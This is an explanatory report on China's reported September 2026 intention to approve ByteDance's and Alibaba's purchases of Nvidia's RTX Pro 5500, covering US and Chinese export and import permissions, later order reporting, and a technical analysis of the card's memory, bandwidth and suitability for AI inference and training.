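# China's September 2026 signal that it would approve purchases of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500

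## Why does an Nvidia chip need permission from two governments to reach a Chinese buyer?

On 27 September 2026, The Information reported that China's industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies about their plans to buy Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500, and had told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A spokesperson for Nvidia, an American company, told Reuters that "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports" both hold back US firms.

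### What the chip is for

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. The design also suits AI, because AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can work on many entries at the same time.

AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a huge body of text or images and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to answer a user's request. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and those chips have to exchange results constantly. A small group of chips can handle each inference request separately, so slower chips and weaker links between them do less harm. Chinese buyers plan to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, according to the Korean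 journalist 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, a GPU board for high-end professional computers. Nvidia's strongest AI products are data-centre accelerators such as the H200 and the newer B300, which have very fast memory and are designed for large linked clusters. Memory speed matters a lot in AI because a chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data.

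Still, a buyer can put workstation cards in a data centre. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) described an earlier card, the RTX Pro 6000D, as a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), citing The Information, reported that ByteDance and other Chinese companies have since found in early tests that they can link large numbers of RTX Pro 5500s to pre-train small models. (Pre-training is the first stage of training and needs the most computation.) This costs more than using accelerators because each card has less memory and handles less data, so the same job takes more cards, electricity and upkeep.

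Chinese companies accept that cost because they have few better options. The card is among the most powerful Nvidia chips they can still buy, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

### The American permission: may the chip leave?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it keeps a list of controlled items and can require companies to get a licence before exporting them. AI chips became a main target in October 2022. The Commerce Department cut off China's access to high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100 to keep them from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It widened the controls a year later. Nvidia has repeatedly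 designed weaker chips to stay within the limits in force at the time.

How US export controls treat a chip depends mostly on its computing power and memory speed. They bar Nvidia from selling the B300 to Chinese buyers but allow sales of the H200 if BIS grants a licence. Reuters describes the RTX Pro 5500 as export-compliant.

The current US licensing policy for the H200 took effect on 15 January 2026 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before then, BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it normally refused them. BIS and other reviewing agencies now judge applications case by case, provided that the exporter certifies in advance that several conditions are met. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American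 users. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of the product to all customers in China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and the presumption of denial remains for chips that leave from any other country. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips, so a licensed H200 has to enter the United States before it can go to China. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample of each batch to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips that do not go towards building up the American technology industry. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review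 Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm note, concluded that the duty would presumably apply to foreign-made chips bound for China under the new policy.

A Chinese company cannot easily avoid these requirements by keeping its chips in another country. The January rule maintains the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are. Many Chinese developers have instead rented Nvidia chips in data centres that other companies run abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule against this practice in November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

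### The Chinese permission: may the chip come in?

An American licence allows Nvidia to sell a chip to China, but China can still refuse to admit it, and since 2025 Beijing has often been the stricter of the two governments. After the United States cleared the H200 in January 2026, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) noted that Chinese authorities had "the final say" on whether the chip could enter the country.

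China has no direct counterpart to BIS for these decisions. Several bodies share them:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the industry ministry, asks companies which foreign chips they want and why, and grants import approvals together with the Ministry of Commerce.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, decides what conditions a buyer must meet.
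- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has ordered companies to stop buying a particular chip.
- Chinese customs controls the border, and can refuse a shipment whatever the buyer has agreed with Nvidia.

This division of labour comes from press reports about particular chips, and Beijing may not follow it every time. The source for the roles of the two ministries and the NDRC is Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, which relied on two unnamed people, only one of whom described the NDRC's part. The report does not mention the CAC, which had told companies four months earlier to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D. A company with one agency's consent therefore has some reason to worry about the others.

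Beijing has also discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before it approves their imports of foreign ones, according to TRT World.

### Rules that nobody publishes

The United States published its January 2026 rule, including the performance limits, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Chinese officials have instead summoned or contacted companies and told them what to do. In August 2025, regulators including MIIT asked companies to explain why they needed Nvidia's H20 instead of a domestic chip, according to *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu and Olcott, 2025). That December, officials summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to emergency meetings and asked them to assess their demand for the H200, according to Liu's *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*. In the summer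 of 2026, officials also told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they might soon receive permission to buy some H200s, according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*.

Officials might like this method because it lets them approve one company's request, refuse another's, and change course without repealing anything. Because the instructions are private, Washington also has no official text to object to. Companies have good reason to comply, since the same ministry will rule on their next request.

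The method makes Chinese policy hard for outsiders to follow. The people who know of an instruction work for the companies that received it or the government that gave it, and they rarely speak under their own names. Bloomberg withheld the names of its sources on the RTX Pro 6000D because the CAC's decision was not public. Ministries usually do not answer reporters' questions, so a false report may go uncorrected.

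In November 2025 two people told Reuters that the Chinese government had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). They did not identify the agency that had issued the order, and could not tell whether it covered the whole country or only some provinces.

Journalists may report that China has allowed a chip when a ministry has announced an intention, granted an approval with conditions to follow, or let a shipment through customs. In January 2026, Reuters' sources said that China had approved H200 purchases by four companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters the same week that Nvidia had received no such information and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. Both accounts can be true, since the sources also said that officials had yet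 to settle the conditions. In September 2026, MIIT reportedly announced only an intention to approve purchases.

Evidence of an order occasionally comes from a company filing. 권 reported that on 13 October 2026 Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500 cards and warned that short supply or foreign technology rules could delay or reduce the delivery. Such a filing is firmer evidence of an order than an anonymous remark, but it does not prove that Beijing has approved the purchase.

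### One order, from request to delivery

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai wants 10,000 H200s for a new data centre. Real buyers have met nearly every obstacle this hypothetical company would face.

The Shanghai company first finds a seller. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the US licensing terms let an approved customer buy up to 75,000 H200s from Nvidia or through an authorised intermediary. The seller applies to BIS for a licence and supplies the certifications. The order can fail at this stage if the Shanghai company cannot show how it screens its remote users, or if Nvidia's sales to China have already reached half of its American shipments. If BIS grants the licence, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer presumably pays the duty and a laboratory tests a sample. A batch whose performance doesn't match the application should not continue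 to China.

The company also needs Beijing's consent, and a prudent buyer would seek it before any chips ship. It tells China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) how many chips it wants and why Chinese ones would not meet its needs. MIIT may refuse or not answer. Many orders stopped at this stage in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not shipped them any.

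Even if the NDRC approves the purchase, its conditions may make the deal unattractive. In January 2026, one person told Reuters that the Chinese licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. If the Shanghai company accepts the conditions and pays, the shipment must still clear customs, whose officers told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country.

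Even after delivery, regulators can also control where a company installs its chips. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, and regulators then blocked it from using them in new data centres, according to two employees cited in Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. If the Shanghai data centre had taken state money, the November 2025 order could have forced the company to remove the chips.

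If the same company ordered 10,000 RTX Pro 5500s instead, and the card falls outside the US licensing requirement, as industry executives expected in September, the company would need no BIS licence and the chips would not have to pass through an American laboratory. Beijing's consent would then be the main political obstacle, which is why a hint from MIIT could matter so much to buyers. Supply is also limited. Nvidia has told customers that it cannot guarantee to fill their orders, and one person told Reuters that buyers might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. At that rate, the Shanghai company would get between 500 and 1,000 cards even with every permission.

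## What did China's industry ministry tell the companies in September 2026?

Every account of what the industry ministry, MIIT, asked and told the companies comes from one article in The Information, which cited two unnamed sources. The companies that heard MIIT intended to approve the purchases remain unnamed, and no formal approval was publicly known by early December 2026.

### The question and the answer

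Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* describes those two sources as people "familiar with the matter". That phrase could refer to an official, an employee of a buyer or someone at a supplier, and both may have learned of the ministry's remarks from the same company.

MIIT asked each company how many cards it planned to buy and what it would use them for, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), an article from The Next Web that ChinaTechNews reposted. The exact date is unknown, but Nvidia unveiled the card only in September, so the ministry probably asked within weeks of the launch.

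Asking a question of this kind does not commit the ministry to anything. When regulators asked companies about the H20 in 2025, they pressed them to justify not buying Chinese chips, but regulators' questions about the H200 were followed by reports of approvals. A company that received only the question in September 2026 could not have known whether the ministry was inclined to approve purchases.

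Some companies reportedly heard more: that the government intended to approve the purchases. This statement is the approval signal.

Accounts of the article differ slightly on who received the signal. Reuters' summary, carried by the American radio station 93.3 The Drive, says the ministry told "some Chinese companies". It names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies the ministry asked, but not among those it told. The Next Web says MIIT told "some of the companies", meaning some of those it had asked. *中國傳考慮放行輝達新晶片採購 阿里巴巴.字節跳動被要求申報需求* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, also says the ministry told only some of the group.

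ByteDance and Alibaba are the obvious guesses for who received the signal, because both are very large buyers and the headline of Liu's article names them as the companies whose purchases Beijing was weighing. But this doesn't establish that either company received it. Beijing has handled Nvidia purchases company by company before, as when it reportedly approved four companies' H200 orders in January, so a favorable signal to one buyer may not apply to another.

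It is also unclear how strong the signal was. Liu's opening line uses "could allow", which is weaker than "intends to approve" because it describes a possibility rather than a plan. The two phrases are consistent if the ministry had told some companies of a plan that the government had not yet carried out.

Reuters' summary attributes the intention to "the government", not just the ministry. If an official used that wording, MIIT may have been speaking for the other agencies that have a say over foreign chips, which would make the signal more valuable to a buyer. But the wording may have changed as it passed from an official to a company, probably through an intermediary to a reporter at another outlet, and then into Reuters' summary.

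### ByteDance's million cards

ByteDance was reportedly considering an order of about one million cards at 85,000 to 90,000 yuan each, or 85 billion to 90 billion yuan in total. 三立新聞網's *川習會進展？中國傳放行輝達RTX晶片 字節跳動擬下訂100萬顆*, a Taiwanese news report of 29 September, put the order at up to $13.4 billion, which matches the higher price at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the lower price gives a total of about $12.7 billion.

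Nvidia was expected to ship about 500,000 cards a quarter to China, starting in late December at the earliest. ByteDance's order of one million cards would take up the entire Chinese supply for two quarters, until about the end of June 2027. If ByteDance received half of each quarter's cards, its order would take a year to fill. This slower schedule was more realistic because Alibaba and other companies had also been asked for their plans, even on September's supply figures, which later reports cut sharply.

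The reported deadline for orders was 30 September, three days after Liu's article appeared. This may be why even a statement of intent was useful to the companies. They risked losing their place in the queue if they waited for formal approval, but Beijing could change its mind after they ordered. The deposits and cancellation terms are not public, but if a company could cancel cheaply, ordering early carried little risk and it had little reason to wait.

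ByteDance was considering buying a million cards, but nothing in the reports indicates that MIIT had agreed to that number. The ministry had asked companies to state quantities, and a company might give a high number if it expected officials to cut it or Nvidia to ration supply.

### What the ministry left open

吳 cautioned that a company's request to buy the chip does not mean that China has cleared it for import or that a sale has taken place. 吳 added that even if Beijing did allow the purchases, it was unclear when it would do so, how many cards each company could buy and what criteria officials would apply.

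The approval date matters because of the delivery schedule. With approval in October, companies could have planned data centres around the first shipments, but if it had come the following spring, the earliest cards would have been held outside China or sold to buyers elsewhere.

The permitted volume could matter even more. "Intends to approve the purchases" might mean every card a company requested or only a fraction of them. A ministry that wants to relieve a shortage without giving up the market to Nvidia could reasonably choose a fraction.

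The criteria are harder to guess, though the ministry's question about uses is a clue. Officials may have wanted to separate inference from training, or a private company's own services from projects that receive state money, which have been under orders to use Chinese chips since 2025. Or they may have asked only to estimate how much demand Chinese chipmakers were failing to meet.

Permission to buy might also come with limits on where a company can install the cards. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, after the United States cleared H200 sales, ByteDance and Tencent were told to keep their first shipments in Hong Kong rather than bring them to mainland China. A similar condition on the RTX Pro 5500 would make it much less useful to a company whose data centres are on the mainland.

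### Nvidia's reply and Beijing's silence

Reuters' first short version of the story included no comment from any of the parties. A fuller version, *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted from CNBC, included Nvidia's complaint about both governments' restrictions, along with the detail that the US controls "cover gaming products released nearly half a decade ago".

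Nvidia's statement neither confirmed nor denied the approval signal. The spokesperson did not mention MIIT or the RTX Pro 5500, and said that American firms "continue to be restricted" by both governments. That suggests Nvidia thought the Chinese obstacle remained. But the company would probably have said the same thing anyway, because it wants Washington to loosen the controls and would gain little by discussing a private Chinese decision before it was final.

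Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not reach the Chinese government either. Reuters could not verify the report on the day of publication because its reporters had not yet found their own sources, which is not evidence that the report was wrong.

Chinese chip shares fell on the story, which suggests that investors took it seriously. But investors were reacting to the same article as everyone else, so the fall is not further evidence that the ministry sent the signal.

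### What later reporting confirmed

On 20 October, Reuters published its own report on orders for the card, citing three unnamed people. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) repeated the delivery schedule those people described. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a much lower estimate of supply. The table compares these accounts with the September reports.

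| September report | Later reporting |
|---|---|
| ByteDance was considering about one million cards | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered more than three million (Reuters) |
| Price of 85,000 to 90,000 yuan, or about $12,700 to $13,400 | About $11,400 (Reuters) |
| Shipments to China from late December | Early samples in December, commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027 (Stan) |
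| About 500,000 cards a quarter for China | Perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the quantities requested (Reuters), later about 1 percent (Tom's Hardware) |
| MIIT asked companies for their purchase plans | No independent confirmation known |
| MIIT told some companies that it intended to approve | No independent confirmation known |

Later information is fairly consistent with the commercial details of the September story and least consistent with its supply estimate. Orders of more than three million cards from three companies would average over a million each, so ByteDance's reported plan was plausible. The October price is 10 to 15 percent lower than the September one, but tax might explain the difference. China charges 13 percent value-added tax on most imported goods, and adding that to $11,400 gives about $12,900, within the September range.

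The account of what the ministry told companies still rests on The Information's two sources. The October orders support it indirectly, because ByteDance and Alibaba depend on regulators' goodwill and would be less likely to order on this scale if MIIT had told them not to.

Companies might also have placed the orders without any encouragement. Computing power was scarce, Nvidia was likely to ration the cards, and a company might have ordered early in the hope that permission would come later. Chinese companies had sought H200s while Beijing's position was still unsettled. The orders therefore make an outright ban in September look unlikely, but they are weak evidence that officials had promised anything.

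DoNews' *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), published on a Chinese technology site the day after Reuters' report, concluded that the purchases clearly complied with domestic rules, because MIIT had told some companies that it planned to approve them. This conclusion assumes the September story is true, so it can't confirm it.

More than three weeks after Liu's report, a mainland site was still openly repeating that the ministry intended to approve purchases of an American chip. Chinese authorities can have unwelcome reports removed, but they seem not to have removed this one. The ministry may have been content for the story to circulate, or nobody there may have thought it worth removing.

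### Had Beijing approved the purchases by December?

No Chinese agency is known to have announced an approval or commented publicly on the September report by early December 2026. Accounts from October and December give large numbers of orders but no date on which MIIT or any other body gave approval.

One of the latest reports, from 3 December, could easily give a different impression because 정 wrote that Chinese companies had secured the card in large quantities and that orders had passed ten million. "Secured" here seems to mean ordered, since Nvidia had told customers to expect commercial deliveries only in 2027. 정 also described the card as available for sale in China because it meets American export rules, which leaves open whether China permits the purchases.

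ByteDance and other companies linked many of the cards together in early tests, so they must have had access to a fair number by the start of December. The location of the tests is not public. If the cards were in mainland China, customs officers had presumably let them in, at least as samples. The companies could also have run the tests abroad, where many of them already rent Nvidia chips.

Beijing usually gives such permission in private, so the lack of an announcement is not a sign of refusal. MIIT could have approved some RTX Pro 5500 orders in October or November without anyone outside the companies finding out. It could equally have done no more than say it intended to approve them, since the companies had placed their orders and Nvidia had few cards to deliver.

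Stronger evidence would be a listed Chinese buyer disclosing that it had received import approval, or Nvidia reporting revenue from the card in China. Neither is likely before the first commercial shipments reach Chinese customs in 2027.

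## What is the RTX Pro 5500, and what AI work can it do?

The RTX Pro 5500 has the same processor as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, and more than two and a half times as much memory. It can run fairly large AI models, but its memory and its links to other cards are too slow for efficient large-scale training. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, found an official product page but no press release when the card appeared in mid-September.

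### The chip and the board

Both cards use the GB202, a large graphics chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. On each card, Nvidia enables 170 of the chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. This gives each card 21,760 CUDA cores, which do general arithmetic. Each card also has 680 Tensor cores, which multiply the large tables of numbers in AI models, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*.

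The RTX Pro 5500's board differs from the gaming card's. It has 84 GB of error-correcting GDDR7 memory, which is useful in machines that run for months without a break, and it can read that memory at 1,398 GB/s. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) lists its maximum power draw as 600 watts, slightly above the gaming card's 575.

An operator can also divide the card into two instances with up to 42 GB each. Each instance has its own memory, cache and computing cores, so two customers can share a card without slowing each other down. 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), which relays Nvidia's description, reports that the card comes with air or liquid cooling and that Nvidia designed it for rack-mounted workstations. DoNews concluded from the power and cooling requirements that the card belongs in a corporate machine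 room.

### How fast does it calculate?

ServerNews and 中华网 do not list a computing speed for the RTX Pro 5500, so the best estimate comes from related cards. NVIDIA rates the RTX Pro 6000, which has 188 multiprocessors, at 4,000 trillion AI operations per second, and the RTX Pro 5000, which has 110, at 2,064 trillion.

These ratings overstate the speed most users get. NVIDIA (2026) states in a footnote to the RTX Pro 5000 datasheet that its figure is for 4-bit numbers "with sparsity", a technique that skips half the multiplications in models whose developers have set the right numbers to zero. Most models do not use it. The dense speed, which counts only the multiplications the chip performs, is half the advertised figure.

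Scaling the dense speeds by the number of multiprocessors gives an estimate of about 1,600 to 1,800 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX Pro 5500, compared with 1,676 trillion for the RTX 5090. The true figure could be nearer 1,200 trillion, because US rules also limit computing speed and Nvidia has slowed this chip before. The RTX 5090 D, a version for China, has as many cores as the RTX 5090 but about 29 percent less AI computing speed.

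The table compares the card with four alternatives. The figures for the Ascend 950PR, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, are the ones Huawei announced in September 2025.

| | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 6000 | H200 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84 GB GDDR7 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 141 GB HBM | 128 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
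| Dense 4-bit speed, trillions per second | 1,200–1,800 (estimate) | 1,676 | About 2,000 | No 4-bit mode | 2,000 |
| Dense 8-bit speed, trillions per second | 600–900 (estimate) | 838 | About 1,000 | 1,979 | 1,000 |
| Links between chips | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| Price | $17,999 US list; about $11,400 in Chinese orders | $1,999 at launch | About $8,565 in late 2025 | About $27,000 in China | No public list price |

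PCIe is the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer. NVLink is Nvidia's faster connection between its own chips, but its Blackwell workstation cards don't have it. The PCIe and NVLink speeds in the table add both directions together, so a PCIe card can transfer about 64 GB/s in each direction at the same time.

The prices are harder to compare because they come from different dates. The US price for the RTX Pro 5500 comes from a reseller, SHI Government Solutions, and the RTX Pro 6000 price comes from another reseller, as reported in CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* (2025). By these prices, the RTX Pro 6000, a better card, cost less than half as much a year earlier, but memory has become expensive since then and GB202 chips are scarce. The RTX 5090's launch price is also out of date. DoNews reported that some Chinese sellers were asking 57,000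 yuan for an RTX 5090, while large customers were quoted about 85,000 yuan for an RTX Pro 5500. At those prices, a buyer would pay about 50 percent more for 2.6 times the memory.

### Why does it have more memory but less bandwidth than the RTX 5090?

A card's memory capacity is the number of memory modules times the size of each. Its bandwidth depends on how many data lines connect the modules to the chip and how fast each line runs. A manufacturer can therefore increase capacity or bandwidth while reducing the other.

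The RTX 5090 has sixteen 2 GB memory modules, each with its own 32 data lines. The 512 lines each carry 28 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,792 GB/s. According to TechRadar, the RTX Pro 5500 has 28 modules of 3 GB, on both sides of the board. Two modules on opposite sides can share one set of 32 lines, which doubles the capacity without adding bandwidth.

The number of lines on the new card is uncertain. ServerNews gives 416, as does a listing Lilly found from PNY, which sells Nvidia's cards. Lilly suspected a typing error and suggested 448. TechRadar's count of 28 modules supports 448, because they would form 14 pairs that each need 32 lines. With 416 lines there would be only 13 pairs, and Nvidia would have to mix 3 GB and 4 GB modules to reach 84 GB, as Lilly noted. If the card has 448 lines, each runs at about 25 billion bits per second, so Nvidia reduced both the number of lines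 and their speed.

The RTX Pro 5500's memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s is just below a 1,400 GB/s limit in US export rules. That limit is a better explanation for the card's bandwidth than the one DoNews gave, which was that the card trades bandwidth for capacity in a way that suits inference. The RTX Pro 6000 uses the same chip and has more of both, so the design did not force Nvidia to choose between them.

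### Why memory speed limits inference

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, from memory. For a single request, the maximum speed is therefore roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each occupies 35 GB. The RTX Pro 5500 can read 35 GB about 40 times a second (1,398 GB/s ÷ 35 GB), which limits it to about 40 tokens a second. An H200 can reach about 137. Both are faster than most people read, but the difference matters for programs that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

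The chip's computing speed hardly affects this result. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for this model. Even at the low estimate of 1,200 trillion operations per second, those operations take about 0.12 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 25 milliseconds, so the processor spends more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data.

The RTX 5090 has more bandwidth but only 32 GB of memory, so this model doesn't fit on it. Part of the model would have to sit in the computer's main memory, which the card would read through the PCIe slot at less than a twentieth of the speed of its own memory. For a model of this size, the RTX Pro 5500's extra capacity matters far more than its lower bandwidth. The RTX 5090 should generate text about 28 percent faster with a model that fits on both cards.

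These speeds are upper limits, and real software often falls short of them by a fifth or more. No independent benchmark of the RTX Pro 5500 was publicly known by early December 2026. DoNews said in October that the card's performance in large installations was still untested, and the reports of early tests by Chinese companies don't include speeds. Tom's Hardware expects it to perform about as well as the RTX 5090. That is reasonable for graphics and for work that depends on computing speed, but too optimistic for generating text.

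### Serving many requests together

A company with millions of users usually groups their requests into batches. The card reads the model's weights once and uses them to produce the next token for every request in the batch. It generates many more tokens in total than it would by handling requests one at a time, although each user waits slightly longer for each token.

Memory limits batch size. For every token in a conversation, the chip stores intermediate results in a key-value cache and reads them back each time it generates a new token. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a 4,000-token conversation. An RTX Pro 5500 has 49 GB left after loading the 35 GB model, enough for about 37 such conversations, compared with about 80 on the H200.

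The table adds the cache to the earlier calculation. Every figure is an upper limit in tokens per second.

| Requests served together | RTX Pro 5500, per user | RTX Pro 5500, total | H200, per user | H200, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 132 | 132 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 86 | 1,370 |
| 37 | 17 | 620 | 57 | 2,130 |
| 80 | Does not fit | Does not fit | 34 | 2,750 |

The RTX Pro 5500 produces about ten times as many tokens per second when it handles 16 requests at once as when it handles one, and each user still gets 25 tokens per second. Even with 16 requests, its processor is mostly idle. Keeping the processor fully busy would take a batch of more than 200 requests, but the memory fills up long before that.

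The H200 also costs less per token for this work, although the RTX Pro 5500 is cheaper per gigabyte of memory. When both chips are fully loaded, the H200 produces more than four times as many tokens at about 2.4 times the price in China. This suggests that Chinese companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly because they expect it to be easier to get.

The card does better at prefill, the first stage of a request, when the model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once, so it uses each weight it reads thousands of times, and computing speed becomes the limit. A 4,000-token prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 560 trillion operations. At full speed, that would take the RTX Pro 5500 between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds using 4-bit arithmetic, and the H200 about 0.3 seconds using 8-bit arithmetic.

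An operator with both kinds of chip could use the workstation cards for prefill and the accelerators to generate the answers. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR with prefill in mind, which is one reason its bandwidth is also modest for a data-centre chip.

### Eight cards in one server

Larger models need several cards, a setup Chinese companies have used with earlier workstation cards. DoNews described a 2025 machine that ran a 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on four RTX 5000 Ada cards with 128 GB of memory in total.

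Server makers already sell machines with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards. Eight RTX Pro 5500s would have 672 GB of memory in total and draw up to 4.8 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server, so cooling them would be a challenge. NVIDIA recommends its 600-watt RTX Pro 6000 Workstation Edition for machines with a single GPU, and sells a lower-power version for workstations with up to four GPUs.

The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would fill almost all of the server's memory and leave no room for a cache. At 4 bits, the model needs about 336 GB, which leaves about the same amount for users' conversations. A model with a trillion parameters would also fit at 4 bits, taking 500 GB. Beyond about 1.3 trillion parameters, a company would need to add a second server or compress the model further.

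DeepSeek-R1 suits these cards better than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits, for each token. Even if the cards work one after another, they could generate up to about 76 tokens a second for a single request. The advantage shrinks in large batches, because different requests use different parameters and the cards have to read most of the model anyway.

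Slow links matter most when the cards work on the same token together. In one common method, tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every layer. Eight cards can then read the 70-billion-parameter model's weights in 3.1 milliseconds instead of 25, which would allow about 320 tokens a second. But the cards have to combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers, or 160 times per token. If each exchange takes 20 microseconds, a plausible figure for PCIe, the exchanges add 3.2 milliseconds per token and cut the speed by about half.

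Prefill puts even more load on the links, because the cards exchange results for thousands of tokens at once. For a 4,000-token prompt, each card would send about 18 GB in total, which would take nearly 290 milliseconds over PCIe, compared with about 40 over the H200's NVLink. The eight cards would need only 40 to 60 milliseconds for the calculations at full speed, so they would spend most of their time exchanging data.

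Operators can avoid much of this overhead by giving each card a group of complete layers, so that it only passes a small result to the next card. A single request then runs no faster than on one card, but the server can work on many requests at once, each at a different stage. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the simplest choice is to run a separate copy on each card, which needs no links between cards. The card's 84 GB of memory makes this possible and may be its biggest advantage over cheaper gaming cards.

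### Why large training runs suit it poorly

Training takes much more memory than inference. A 4-bit model needs half a byte per parameter for inference, while a common training method needs about 16 bytes to hold the weight, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. At 16 bytes per parameter, one RTX Pro 5500 has room for a model of about 5 billion parameters and an eight-card server for about 42 billion, before counting the intermediate results that training must also store.

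The card's fast 4-bit arithmetic is also less useful for training. Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because 4-bit training is harder to keep accurate. At 16 bits, the RTX Pro 5500 probably performs 300 to 450 trillion operations per second, less than half the H200's 989 trillion.

The links between cards are a bigger problem. In a typical training run, each card processes a different part of the data, and then all the cards combine their corrections before the next step. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens per step, with the weights and corrections spread across all its cards. Each card has to receive about 420 GB per step, which takes at least 6.6 seconds over PCIe.

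That delay matters more as more cards share the work. With 1,000 cards, each gets 4,000 tokens per step and needs about 12 seconds to process them, assuming it sustains 140 trillion operations per second. The transfers can run during much of that time. With 10,000 cards, each calculates for only 1.2 seconds per step and the transfers take more than five times as long, so adding more cards would barely speed up the run.

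Clusters of H200s avoid much of this traffic. Developers can use NVLink to split each layer across the eight chips in a server, so each chip exchanges only about an eighth as much data with other servers. They can split layers across RTX Pro 5500s in the same way, but the chips' slow links make that time-consuming too.

Enough of these cards could supply the computing power for a large training run. At the same sustained speed, 10,000 cards could do the calculations for pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, in about four weeks if moving data took no time. A company could get closer to four weeks by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them, though both can make training less effective.

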